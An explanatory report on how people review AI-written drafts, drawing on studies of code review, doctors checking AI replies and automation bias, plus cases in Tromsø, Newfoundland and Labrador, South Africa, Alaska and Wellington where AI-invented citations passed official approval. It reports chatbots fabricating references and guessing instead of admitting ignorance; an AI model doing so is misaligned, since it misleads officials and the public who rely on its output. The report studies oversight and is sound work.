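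Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later undid (reverted) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence for lighter review, and it counts against assuming that unread work must be bad. He and colleagues caution that the company may have labeled mainly its safer changes as AI-written, that a rising volume of changes dilutes the share of reverts, and that neither measure captures security incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

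A town should be careful about taking reassurance from the company's experience. AI reviewers checked most of the company's changes, and its developers could undo a bad one by submitting another. An error in a hazard plan may go unnoticed until a flood, and the council must vote again to correct it.

Other software studies offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of 224 organizations' public code, reports that human review generally declined as signs of AI use increased. Organizations typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. The software company StrongDM goes further and tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code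 at all, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). StrongDM chose openly to forgo review, unlike a council that skims a 60-page plan.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries who does the extra work when a draft arrives without enough explanation. They use the term "reviewability debt" for the reasons, tests and ownership that an author leaves out of generated work and a reviewer has to make up for. Nearly 78% of respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common.

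These reviewers said they were stricter with AI. When asked about a change that reorganizes code without altering what it does and has passed automated tests, 52% said they would probably accept it from a human without further explanation, but only 20% said so for AI. The AI question always came second and was worded a little differently, so the true gap may be smaller. Two-thirds wanted AI-written changes to pass automated tests before they would start reading, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. About 65% said a vague, generic description made them more likely to put off or skip the review.

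That seems inconsistent with the silent approvals at the company, but the two studies measured different things. Rahman and colleagues recorded what people say they do, and many of their respondents came from open-source projects, where maintainers can refuse work. The company's reviewers had a target to meet. The studies agree in one respect, since AI-written changes at the company drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get through review. A council can also refuse work, unless a grant deadline or an expiring plan forces it to accept.

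### When approving unread is reasonable

A flawed document can be worth having when the alternative is none. Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell compared how well state laws worked in three areas: bullying among children, vaping by minors and organ donor registration. The more a state had copied, the worse its law did, with success falling by about 12%, Jansa told Route Fifty (*The Problem With Copycat Legislation*, 2022). But a copied law still did better than none. The study does not establish why copying hurts, though Jansa suspects that states that skip the negotiation also miss problems with carrying out the law and end up with less support for it. Nobody has shown that AI drafts do worse by a similar amount, but if they do, a town with an expired hazard plan should probably still accept one.

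Approving a plan unread is also defensible when an error would do little harm and be easy to reverse, and the body that approved it would bear the consequences, as with a misworded notice about library hours. An error in a zoning ordinance meets none of these conditions, because landowners and neighbors bear much of the harm and may have built or sued before anyone notices.

The argument for rational rubber-stamping is weakest on the error rate. The generalist in the example should stop reading once fewer than 2.4% of drafts contain a serious error, but a town can learn that rate only by checking drafts. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.4%, the town would need to check about 123 comparable documents in a row and find no serious errors, using a method that never misses one. Few small towns adopt that many plans in a decade, and the chatbot will have changed many times by then.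 Without such a record, a council that approves plans unread is guessing that the error rate is low enough to justify doing so. Most councils will probably guess from how well the text reads, which is a poor guide to its accuracy.

Reading a draft can also help a council decide what it wants, a benefit the calculation leaves out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal knows what it values and lacks only information about the options. A council often has to argue over a draft to work out its preferences, such as how close to houses a data center may stand or which road to raise first. If it approves the draft unread, the drafter makes those choices, even if the document contains no errors.

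## What human reviewers catch and miss in AI drafts

Most measurements of how well people check AI drafts come from medicine. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through online portals. A doctor reads each draft, corrects any errors and sends it under their own name. A town manager who signs an AI-written plan is in much the same position, except that the doctor has years of training in the subject of the draft.

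In 2025 Biro and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* on a simulation of this arrangement. They gave 20 practicing primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to review and edit. Four of the replies contained a serious fault, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- a typo in the name of a drug
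- out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccines
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each fault, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited.

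Together, these figures imply that for each faulty draft, at least four of the 20 doctors changed something but left the fault in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the draft. The doctors' own opinions are even weaker evidence, since 90% of them afterwards called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suspect that attention dropped because most of the drafts were fine. If they are right, a better model could make each remaining error harder to catch, because reviewers would see errors less often. They did not vary the share of faulty drafts, though, so this is a guess. No patient was at risk in the study, and because the doctors had an AI draft for every message, the study does not show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis without one.

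Doctors answering real patient messages seem choosier. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several of them pilots with real messages. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one pilot, about 20% in another and 17.5% in a third, where only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. These rates show that a doctor who dislikes a draft will often write the reply instead, but they don't measure how many errors clinicians caught in the drafts they used. A town with no planner can't write its own 60-page hazard plan, so it will probably rely on the draft more than these doctors did.

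### When review works

The best-known figure in favor of human review comes from a study of speech recognition software, not language models. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016 and found that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure in a survey of AI tools that write up medical and dental appointments.

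Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared all three versions with a careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change the meaning of the note and so affect the patient's care. In one note the software transcribed Rapamune, a drug given after transplants, as Verapamil, a heart drug.

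| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by about 91%, and the doctors' review cut the remaining errors by roughly half. Transcriptionists specialize in this kind of error and normally have the recording to check the text against. The doctors had been present for the events in the note. Someone at a town hall who reads an AI-written flood plan usually has none of these advantages.

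Some faults in a plan resemble transcription errors, because a reviewer can check them against a reliable text. The wrong district name in Kingsland's ordinance, for example, could be checked against the zoning code. No such text exists for a cost estimate that the model made up.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they compare carefully and their whole task is to find them. Zhou and colleagues had a computational linguist and a medical student mark errors independently, and on a sample of 33 notes each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were trivial changes of wording, but about a fifth involved clinical information.

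### Why omissions get through

One patient in the 2016 notes had a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed," and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor who signed the note restored it. The sentence reads normally without the phrase, so nothing in it gives a reviewer a reason to check it.

Dropped words made up 35% of all errors in the raw text and 41% in the signed notes. When doctors reviewed the text, they reduced dropped words by 24% and words replaced by a wrong one by 42%. But wrongly added words fell by only 18%, so the counts only partly fit O´Kane and colleagues' explanation that omissions are hard to find because a reviewer has to recognize what is absent without any cue in the text.

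Omissions are also common in text from language models. O'Kane and colleagues cite research on AI-written clinical notes in which 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were wrongly left out. If nobody corrected them, 44% of the inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. A reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss the omissions, which were more common.

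People who know the case can notice what is missing. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of AI summaries of patients' records, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments and complained more often of missing information than of invented information. The comments can't show what the doctors overlooked, but they suggest that local knowledge gives a small town an advantage in checking a plan. A road foreman who remembers which culvert failed in the last flood may notice that the plan omits it, even if an outside engineer doesn't.

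### Inattention and inability

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to look less hard for evidence against it. It probably builds up in steps. After several good drafts, a reviewer expects the next one to be good too. Because the reviewer reads the draft before thinking about the problem, they check whether the answer looks acceptable instead of working out what it should be. A plausible draft usually passes, so the reviewer never opens the chart or zoning code that would reveal an error. If the error causes no immediate trouble, the reviewer learns nothing from it and reads the next draft the same way.

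*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that they could easily have checked. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The article likens the weak form to complacency and links it to negligence. It also covers cases where people rely on a machine's silence. A reviewer does this when they assume that dams pose no problem because the draft never mentions them.

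Reviewers can also miss an error because they don't know enough to recognize it. A councilor may read a flood plan carefully and skeptically and still not notice that a flood elevation is wrong. One way to distinguish lack of knowledge from inattention is to point to the faulty line and ask the reviewer whether it is right. If the reviewer can't answer, paying more attention would not have helped. Kingsland's water superintendent passed this test on the $25 fee, so the city had the knowledge to catch that error.

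A reviewer's chance of catching a fault is *a* × *k*, where *a* is the probability that the reviewer examines the faulty passage closely and *k* is the probability that the reviewer recognizes the fault after examining it. Suppose a doctor has *a* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.9, which gives 36%, close to what Biro and colleagues found. A town clerk who reads an engineering appendix just as attentively but has *k* = 0.1 catches 4%. These values are invented, but more attention always helps little when *k* is low. A warning that doubles attention raises the doctor's chance to 72% and the clerk's to only 8%. The clerk needs a higher *k*, which means training in the subject or help from someone who has it.

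Biro and colleagues measured how often doctors missed errors, but did not separately measure how carefully they read and whether they could recognize the errors. Some of the doctors may not have recognized ketoacidosis from a written message. But any primary care doctor who looked properly should have been able to spot a typo in a drug name, and at least 13 of 20 did not. That result is hard to explain except by inattention.

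### What training changes

Teaching reviewers that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to fix their inattention. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions. The other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, only that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect them from the errors.

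Expertise in the subject seems to help more. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

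That comparison is between good advice and bad advice, so part of the drop is the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* covers a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct AI advice made a right decision far more likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the level without AI.

A smaller simulation points the same way. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* studied 20 radiology residents who assessed written breast-imaging cases. The odds of being misled were about one-eleventh as high for the more advanced residents (odds ratio 0.09), but with only 20 people, the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

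The two causes also reinforce each other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. In the formula, a low *k* also lowers *a*. The clerk who can't judge the engineering appendix has little reason to read it closely, so the 4% in the example is probably too high.

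### Officials and selective adherence

Some research on public officials, however, finds no automation bias. The largest relevant experiment comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how the chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task.

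Some participants decided without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both systems to the same extent, so the warning made no visible difference.

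Participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Still, participants who decided alone tended to favor women, while those with the generic AI favored men. Human oversight did not remove the AI's bias, even though the reviewers were willing to overrule it.

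Participants also tended to pick the kind of applicant they had said they liked, with or without AI. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A council that adopts one hazard plan every few years gets even less feedback.

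Gaudeul and colleagues drew on earlier experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This is *selective adherence*, accepting advice when it fits what one already believes. The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm.

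Both projects tested a recommendation about a person, which an official can compare with a few facts on the same screen. A draft ordinance has no grade for the reader to accept or reject, and its choices are spread over many clauses. Selective adherence may still occur with ordinances too. A council that wants to keep data centers out has little motive to look for faults in a draft that does so, and one Kingsland council member praised the text without knowing who had written it.

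### Longer texts and readers without the answer

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with office work that is closer to document review. In it, 214 people reviewed AI output for writing tasks, such as analyzing a long set of product reviews. The AI listed the steps it would take and then wrote a draft, and participants judged whether the result was ready to use. They judged material with planted errors less accurately than sound material. Participants had the source text and needed no special training to read product reviews, so inattention is a likelier cause than lack of expertise.

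Ghosh and colleagues also had some participants answer questions about the AI's plan before judging it. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, but participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful. They misjudged which questions helped them most, much as Biro's doctors misjudged the drafts.

People who don't know the answer and can't look it up can still question the model. The study *Confirmation bias* (2025) had participants do this with GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old, and found no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone. However, in 40 conversations where the model's original guess was wrong, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the right answer by asking in different ways, or both. That is encouraging for a clerk with no engineer to call,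 but it depends on the model giving inconsistent answers, and a newer model may repeat the same error consistently.

Many people suspect that fluent prose makes errors harder to see. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible because confident wording can make output seem more reliable than it is, but none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly. Length is probably also a problem. In one comparison that Hu and colleagues cite, AI replies to patients were about three times as long as clinicians' replies. In a trial of 122 doctors, access to AI drafts increased reading time without reducing reply time. Neither result shows how many more errors reviewers miss when a document is long, or when a council receives it only three days before a vote.

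### What this means for councils and boards

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a small council, a village clerk or a charity's trustees check an AI-written plan for planted errors. Any estimate of how many errors such reviewers would catch is therefore an extrapolation, mostly from studies of doctors reading a few paragraphs about their own subject.

Councilors would probably catch technical faults at a lower rate than the doctors' one in three or so. They know less about flood modeling than doctors know about medicine, their documents are much longer, and people defer more when they can't check. Councilors may do better than the doctors did on faults about the town itself, such as a closed fire station that the plan still counts on, because they know the town firsthand, as a doctor checking a note knows a visit he or she attended.

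A council also has several readers. If each of seven members had an independent 10% chance of catching an error, the council would catch it 52% of the time. In practice, their chances are not independent. If no member can recognize a wrong flood elevation, having seven readers doesn't help. Additional readers should help most when they know different things, as a farmer, a nurse and a retired builder might.

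All of these experiments also make human review look better than it can be in practice, because the researchers asked people to review. Young's survey found that staff in some state and local government workplaces rarely or never do, and the experiments' catch rates don't apply to drafts that nobody reviews.

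## How a mistake in a draft becomes official fact

A chatbot's answer usually passes through several people before it becomes official. An employee pastes it into a staff report, a manager forwards the report, elected members vote on it, the government publishes the result, and other offices cite the publication. *Error propagation* is the spread of a mistake through these steps into decisions and later documents that rely on it.

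Each person who receives the draft knows less than the last about where its sentences came from. The employee knows which paragraphs ChatGPT wrote and may have seen a warning that a figure was uncertain. The manager sees a finished report from a colleague. People who read the plan on the town's website see the town as its author.

Publication can also make an error harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot invents a study of flood damage, and a town's hazard plan takes a figure from it. Anyone who looks up the study will find that it doesn't exist. But if the town's next grant application cites the hazard plan for the same figure, anyone who checks that citation will find the invented figure in a real plan, with the council's approval on the first page.

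### Tromsø's school closures

Tromsø, in northern Norway, has about 77,000 residents and 38 public schools, according to an inspection report by Statsforvalteren, the county governor. In January 2024 the municipality set up a project group to propose a new structure for its schools and kindergartens, which in practice meant choosing some to close. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), an evaluation the municipality commissioned from the consulting firm PwC.

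The group was short of people. Its adviser from the schools department left in September 2024, others took long sick leave, and the municipality had a hiring freeze. Several people told PwC that the group lacked expertise in schools, finance and writing. Members used ChatGPT, mostly through private accounts, to help with the writing. It summarized a text on school size that the group already had. Someone then asked it for sources, and it produced references to fit the claims already made, including publications that don't exist.

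Someone left a comment in the working draft asking whether AI had generated the sources. The three people leading the work told PwC that they had started checking the reference list but never finished, and that they had lost two days when the municipality moved the deadline forward. No one person was responsible for following up the comment. The municipality had adopted an AI policy that September requiring employees always to check AI text, but it gave them no training. PwC could not tell whether the policy was already in force when the group used ChatGPT.

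Senior managers received the documents on Friday, February 14, 2025. The group presented them to heads of schools and other units on Monday, and the municipality opened a public consultation on Tuesday. The managers said they had too little time to read them, and PwC judged their review too general to catch errors in the references.

University staff who train teachers found the fault when they looked up the references while writing a response to the consultation. Three school researchers did the groundwork, according to a report on the newspaper Nordlys's own coverage, published by the journalism association SKUP (2026). Two local newspapers broke the story on March 27, and the municipality stopped the consultation before the council had voted. The council played no part in the discovery. The education director resigned, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*.

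Only seven of the report's 18 references existed, according to Pivot to AI's *Norwegian city used AI to generate report that recommended closing schools* (2025), a blog post that draws on Norwegian news reports. PwC lists seven of the other 11 as AI inventions. The remaining four are unexplained and may be garbled versions of real works. One of the invented references was a book on school quality attributed to Thomas Nordahl, a real professor who never wrote it.

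PwC concluded that the false references did not affect the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 on fewer, larger schools. That makes the AI error less serious, but it also means that the research chapter could hardly have changed the outcome. PwC could not work out how the group had weighed the council's principles or how it had chosen the schools. This fault is arguably worse than the invented references, and checking them would not have revealed it.

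Journalists at the newspaper iTromsø built an AI tool to search thousands of pages of municipal records and used it to work out the cost per pupil at each school. *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the municipality copied the published figures into its own report. Nobody has reported a mistake in those figures. If there had been one, the newspaper and the municipality would have appeared to confirm each other.

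### Newfoundland and Labrador, South Africa and Alaska

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published two flawed reports before anyone outside noticed. One of them, the Education Accord, is a ten-year plan for schools and colleges with 110 "calls to transformation," released on August 28, 2025, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025). Two education professors led the work, which took 18 months and cost C$755,000. In September, the public broadcaster Radio-Canada revealed that the 418-page report contained at least 15 false citations, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. One cited a 2008 National Film Board film that doesn't exist, according to a CBC story quoted by Price (2025) in *Canada*.

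It is still unclear who put the false citations in the report. The professors said they did not know where the errors arose and could only assume it was within government. The education minister at the time denied that anyone had used AI to create the report, according to the radio station VOCM, and said the errors had not affected its recommendations. After a change of government, the department said that AI had generated the false citations, and it hired an editing firm to check every reference. If the drafters had recorded where each reference came from, there would have been little to argue about.

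The second report was a plan for the province's health workforce, for which the consulting firm Deloitte received C$1.6 million. The Independent found at least four citations in it to works that don't exist. The plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring. CTV News reported that one of the invented articles was about the cost-effectiveness of recruiting and keeping health workers locally, which would matter to a province choosing between local and overseas recruitment. The government didn't find the faults before publishing either report.

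South Africa's draft national AI policy received more formal approvals than any of these documents. The Cabinet approved it on March 25 and April 1, 2026, and the government published it for comment on April 10, according to *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (Nozulela, 2026). The news site News24 then discovered that several academic journals the draft cited were fictitious (ITWeb, 2026). An internal review confirmed the problem, and the government withdrew the draft on April 26. At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

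South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, thought someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). He admitted that his department had failed to spot them before releasing the draft (Semafor, *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources*, 2026). The Cabinet had also missed them when it approved the draft.

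In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used AI while drafting a resolution on phones in schools, and four of the six studies cited in the published draft didn't exist. Bishop said she had noticed the problem before the state education board met and had sent its members corrected citations. This is the only one of these cases in which the drafter reported catching the error before the vote. But the Alaska Beacon, a news site, found that some of the errors remained in the version she said the board had voted on.

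### Wellington's 330 excess staff

In August 2025, the chief executive of Wellington City Council in New Zealand commissioned Deloitte to look for savings. The resulting staffing report cost NZ$435,000, and RNZ covered it on November 25 in *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025). No one has alleged that the report contains invented sources.

The council later documented several faults in how Deloitte had reached that number. According to Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, Deloitte had counted current employees and vacant roles twice, and had assumed that everyone earned a full-time salary and that any job with "project" in its title was a duplicate. It had also used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group. A council paper from late August 2026 said that Deloitte had overstated staffing costs by NZ$21.5 million and that 284 would be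 more accurate than 330, without allowing for other assumptions that might be wrong.

The correction removed 46 of the supposedly excess jobs and left the rest, so the general finding may still hold. But the council took nine months to publish the correction. Public accounts don't identify who first noticed the double-counting. Wellington's council did help find or confirm the faults, whereas outsiders found those in Tromsø, Newfoundland and Labrador, and South Africa.

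AI's part in the report is uncertain, and a person could also have made the mistake of counting vacancies twice. In a radio interview on September 1, 2026, the mayor, Andrew Little, said that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but did not say which. Deloitte had said the week before that it used AI tools where appropriate, that a human had to sign off on any findings, and that it was satisfied with the report's conclusions.

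A report's numbers can be repeated without its warnings. On the day Wellington City Council released its Deloitte report, the public-sector union PSA (2025) pointed out that, according to the fine print, the report's assumptions needed validating and should not be used for decisions. The council's chief executive said its job was to test Deloitte's views, as quoted in Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025). A Newstalk ZB commentator later told listeners that a recent report suggested the council might need to get rid of "a couple of hundred staff," and did not mention the fine print in that passage.

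### Which errors are hard to find

The errors in these cases differ mainly in what it takes to notice them. The table ranks six kinds of error, roughly from easiest to hardest for a small town to find in its own documents.

| Error | What the checker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A search engine and a library catalog | A book that Thomas Nordahl never wrote |
| Wrong local fact | Someone who knows the place | A plan that relies on a closed fire station |
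| Wrong legal reference | The current law, and enough knowledge to tell which part applies | A zoning district that Kingsland doesn't have |
| Arithmetic fault | A calculator, or sometimes the original data | Wellington's double-counted staff |
| Omission | A separate idea of what the document should contain | A flood plan without the culvert that failed last time |
| Conclusion the evidence doesn't support | Time, expertise and all of the evidence | Tromsø's unexplained choice of schools |

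Which mistakes are easiest to spot depends on who is checking. A local resident can spot the closed fire station at once, but a reviewer in the state capital probably can't. Arithmetic mistakes vary even more in how hard they are to find. Anyone can add up a column, but finding Wellington's double-counting would have required a list of employees to compare with the list of vacancies.

The last two kinds of mistake are hard to catch because no single sentence in the document is wrong. A reviewer could confirm every statement in a flood plan and still not notice that it leaves out a culvert. To check a conclusion about which school to close, the reviewer has to redo part of the work to see whether the same evidence would support closing a different one.

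A chatbot may also cite a real article for something the article doesn't say. Checking that the article exists takes a minute, but checking that it supports the claim means getting a copy and reading it. In practice, this fault is closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

### Why invented references dominate the record

In Tromsø, the two Canadian reports, South Africa and Alaska, the error that made the news was an invented reference. Invented references probably made the news because they are the main AI error that outsiders can catch, and they may not be the main error AI makes in official documents.

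Journalists can check a report's references without the municipality's help, and without studying its budget and school districts or taking a position on closures. When iTromsø received the tip from the university, its journalists searched the web, university archives, a library database and the national register of research, and phoned the researchers named in the report. The result was also hard to dispute, because the question was only whether the cited books existed. Deloitte, by contrast, still stood by its Wellington conclusions after the council had listed its errors.

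The other advantage of an invented reference is that it points to AI. iTromsø spent months trying to find out which other parts of the school report came from a chatbot. A commercial detector flagged half the references but little of the text, so the journalists built their own, which could show only that passages resembled AI writing. They got proof when the county governor ruled that Norway's freedom of information law covers chat logs, and the municipality handed over several hundred pages. An omission or a wrong sum looks the same whether a person or a model made it, so most such errors would never enter a list of AI failures, even if somebody found them.

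The public record can be badly distorted when outsiders discover some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 plans contain a fabricated citation and 300 leave out an important local risk. If outsiders discover half of the fabricated citations and 2% of the omissions, the record will contain 50 fabricated citations and six omissions. Omissions would be only about one-eighth as common as fabricated citations in the record, although they are three times as common in the plans.

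The Tromsø case partly supports this. The documents had been public for 37 days before the story broke, and many parents and staff had complained at public meetings about their thin analysis and weak facts, but the consultation stopped only because of the missing references. On April 2, six days after the first story, iTromsø reported 100 arithmetic errors that had been in the school documents all along, and the next day it reported that the documents also included several pages copied from old research. The study of AI-written medical notes cited earlier, in which wrongful omissions were more common than inventions, also suggests that the easily checked errors are not the whole problem.

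Invented references may be among the most common errors as well as the easiest to find. The known cases can't settle how common they are, because nobody chose the documents at random or checked them for every kind of error. The cases are reliable evidence that invented references get through approval, but poor evidence of how often this happens or what other errors get through.

The record also overrepresents large governments. The group in Tromsø lacked the expertise and staff to check its document, but Tromsø is a city of 77,000, not a small town. Newfoundland and Labrador, South Africa and Wellington had the means to check their reports or could have made checking a condition of payment, but they failed to do so, as did Alaska's education department. Khrono's *Brukte fiktive forskningsartikler i skolekutt-rapport* describes a similar case in Alver, another Norwegian municipality, which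 changed a school-closure document after it turned out to cite articles invented by AI. Villages are missing from the list, probably because few reporters and no university departments read their plans. Their error rate could be higher or lower than Tromsø's.

### Three signatures, one check

Governments often have several people approve a document, assuming that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a draft needs approval from an employee, a manager and a council, each of whom would catch 40% of its errors if they checked it properly. If they check independently, 60% of the errors get past the employee, 36% also get past the manager, and about 22% get past all three. If the manager and the council instead trust that the employee has checked, 60% of the errors remain, even though the document has the same three approvals.

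Real offices are probably somewhere in between. If the manager and the council each check properly a quarter of the time, independently of each other, and otherwise trust the employee, about 49% of the errors survive. The extra approvals catch some errors, but far fewer than someone counting the signatures would expect.

The share of errors that survive can also exceed 60%, because an employee who expects the manager to read closely may check less carefully. If that cuts the employee's catch rate to 20% and the others still trust the employee, 80% of the errors survive. In Tromsø, everyone had some reason to think that the references were someone else's job. The people leading the work wanted senior managers to be more closely involved, while the managers thought they should not be handling details. They rarely read one another's text, and each was responsible for checking their own.

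Even careful readers miss the same errors if they lack the same knowledge. Suppose three people review a draft in which half of the errors are technical ones that none of them can recognize, and each independently catches 80% of the rest. Each reader catches 40% of all the errors, but about 50% get past all three.

The university staff in Tromsø were useful because they did not take the municipality's word and knew the field well enough to be suspicious of an important-looking book they had never heard of. But their independent check came after publication, and only because the subject interested them. A council can get some of the same benefit by giving each reader a different task, with one looking up references, another redoing the sums and a third listing what the plan ought to mention. Checking even a few references can reveal a problem. If 11 of 18 are missing, two picked at random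 will include at least one missing reference about 86% of the time.

### Models that guess and models that admit ignorance

When a model guesses at a fact instead of declining to answer, the guess hides a gap that somebody could otherwise have seen. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guesses instead of declining to answer.

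This rate is the share of questions the model fails to answer correctly, rather than of all questions, to which it gives a false answer instead of responding "I don't know." Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 60% gives 12 false answers and responds "I don't know" to the other eight questions. A model with a rate of 5% gives one false answer and responds "I don't know" 19 times. The two are equally accurate, but a town clerk would have far fewer invented facts to find in the second model's work.

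A council can't use such a rate to estimate how many errors a plan will contain. The test consists of separate questions, while a plan mixes facts, local judgments and text that the employee supplied. A model that can search the web may also do better on references than its score implies, and small offices may use free accounts that run a different model from the one tested. But a council should not assume that a newer or more capable model has stopped guessing, because a model can answer more questions correctly without becoming more likely to decline the ones it can't answer.

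If models stopped inventing references, readers could trace a claim to a source that exists, and fewer governments would have to withdraw documents over their bibliographies. If a model left a blank where it lacked a source, the employee would also have a reason to find one or drop the claim.

The other kinds of error would not fall as much. A model that cites only real articles can still leave out a culvert that nobody has written about. It can add correctly but total the wrong list of employees. And if staff have already settled on a conclusion, as Tromsø's council largely had in 2021, a more accurate model can give them real studies that favor it and leave out the ones that don't.

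If AI-written plans cited only real sources, scandals would probably decline faster than errors, because outsiders would lose their easiest test, which is checking whether the sources exist. If all 18 references in Tromsø's school report had been real, the report might have gone to a vote with its arithmetic errors still in it.

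## Why documents from different places grow alike

*Homogenization* is the growing similarity of documents that different bodies write for different circumstances. The invented references in Tromsø affected one city's school plan, but if a model tends to leave the same thing out of every flood plan it writes, dozens of towns can end up with the same gap. Someone who reads only one of the plans will have no reason to think the problem is widespread.

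Governments copied text long before chatbots existed. State legislatures, for example, copied model bills. Blaming AI for the similarity of today's documents therefore requires evidence that they are more alike than earlier ones. It also matters whether the documents share only phrasing, which may be harmless, or make the same decisions.

### How researchers measure likeness

Many recent studies use an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers usually train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. To compare two documents with vectors u and v, researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

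cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

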